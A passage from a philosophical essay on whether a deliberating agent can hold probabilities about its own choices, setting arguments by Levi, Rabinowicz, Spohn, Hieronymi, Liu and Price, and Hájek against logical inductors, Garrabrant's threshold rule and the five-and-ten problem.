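Levi's argument also uses a bet. Suppose an agent prefers option *a* to option *b*, and can buy a ticket that pays 1 if it chooses *a*. At any price up to 1, it can buy the ticket and choose *a* without losing anything. Its fair price for the ticket is therefore 1, so it is certain that it will choose *a*. But by the weak thesis, an option that the agent is certain it will not choose is no longer an option. Only the rational choices would remain, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi concludes that the agent should not assign probabilities to its own choices.

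Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. For example, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but would not accelerate if unsure about changing lanes. Likewise, an agent that doubts whether it will choose *a* should not pay 1 for the ticket. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) answers that a deliberating agent controls the whole combination and so cannot have such doubts, and that an agent that has them is predicting its behaviour rather than deliberating.

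These arguments apply less directly to a logical inductor, because the traders place the bets, not the agent. A trader that buys shares in "the agent takes the 10" cannot then decide to take the 10, and the trader's winnings are not part of the agent's utility. The trader is more like an onlooker, and Spohn and Levi both allow onlookers to predict what an agent will do. But a rich trader, unlike a mere onlooker, can influence the agent's choice through the forecasts.

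Spohn also argues that these probabilities have no use. A decision-maker takes the option it likes most, however probable that option is. Levi agrees, saying that an agent could have such probabilities but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Rabinowicz replies that they could help an agent decide where to direct its attention, since it need not think long about an unattractive option that it will probably not choose. This is a real use, but it could make a self-confirming belief worse, because the agent would think least about the options it knows least about. Garrabrant's threshold rule instead uses the probabilities to direct the agent to its least likely options.

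In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that an agent can be certain of what they will choose and still make the choice. Someone may be confident that they will adopt a child because a close friend they trust tells them so, before they have come to see the reasons as sufficient and decided. Deciding would be pointless if they believed that the outcome did not depend on their decision, as when a person has a 30 per cent chance of developing an illness whatever they do. That person is uncertain about the outcome but has nothing to decide, whereas someone who is sure they will adopt because they are sure they will decide to adopt still has to make that decision.

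If Hieronymi is right, the agent that takes the 5 makes no mistake in being sure that it will do so. Hieronymi adds that people can settle on an action without seriously imagining a future in which they do otherwise. Garrabrant's agent cannot do this, because its rule requires a forecast for each option.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a modest version of the strong thesis. They compare a deliberating agent to a detective, Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it and is now thinking over new evidence. Reporting her confidence as 75 per cent would be misleading, and she has not yet replaced it with a new figure. Liu and Price regard such gaps as a normal part of updating and think much of the dispute is about what to call a credence, or degree of belief. But this kind of gap ends when deliberation ends, whereas the agent that takes the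 5 finishes deliberating every day and its forecast for the 10 is no better afterwards.

If the strong thesis were right, "the agent takes the 10" would have no probability. The ratio formula would then give the choice rule no conditional expectation for either the 10 or the 5, and the threshold rule would have nothing to compare with ε. Levi accepts a similar consequence for the original form of evidential decision theory, which assigns a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's own acts. He also rejects the usual statement of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever prediction it makes. To find the probability of each prediction given each choice, the agent needs a probability for the prediction itself. If that is 50 per cent, the agent's probability of taking one box must also be 50 per cent, which the strong thesis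 forbids.

Gaps in an agent's credences about its own actions would also spread to other propositions. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) rejects the thesis partly because credence gaps threaten the ratio formula and other foundations of Bayesian theory. In an example that Liu and Price quote, Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can have none for her worrying. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's utility depends entirely on its action, so "the agent's utility is 1" would have no probability either. A logical inductor has a price for every sentence, so it could not satisfy the strong thesis without major changes.

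Levi and Rabinowicz agree that an agent can keep choosing by conditional expectations if it has probabilities for the consequences of each act but none for the acts themselves. Rabinowicz requires only that someone could consistently fill in the missing probabilities, and that the ratio formula then holds for every act with a probability above 0. Demski's proposed basic contracts would give a market similar conditional forecasts. The agent would never have to divide by zero, but its forecast for the 10 could still be 0.02, because Rabinowicz's requirement places no limit on that forecast if the probability of taking the 10 is filled in as 0.
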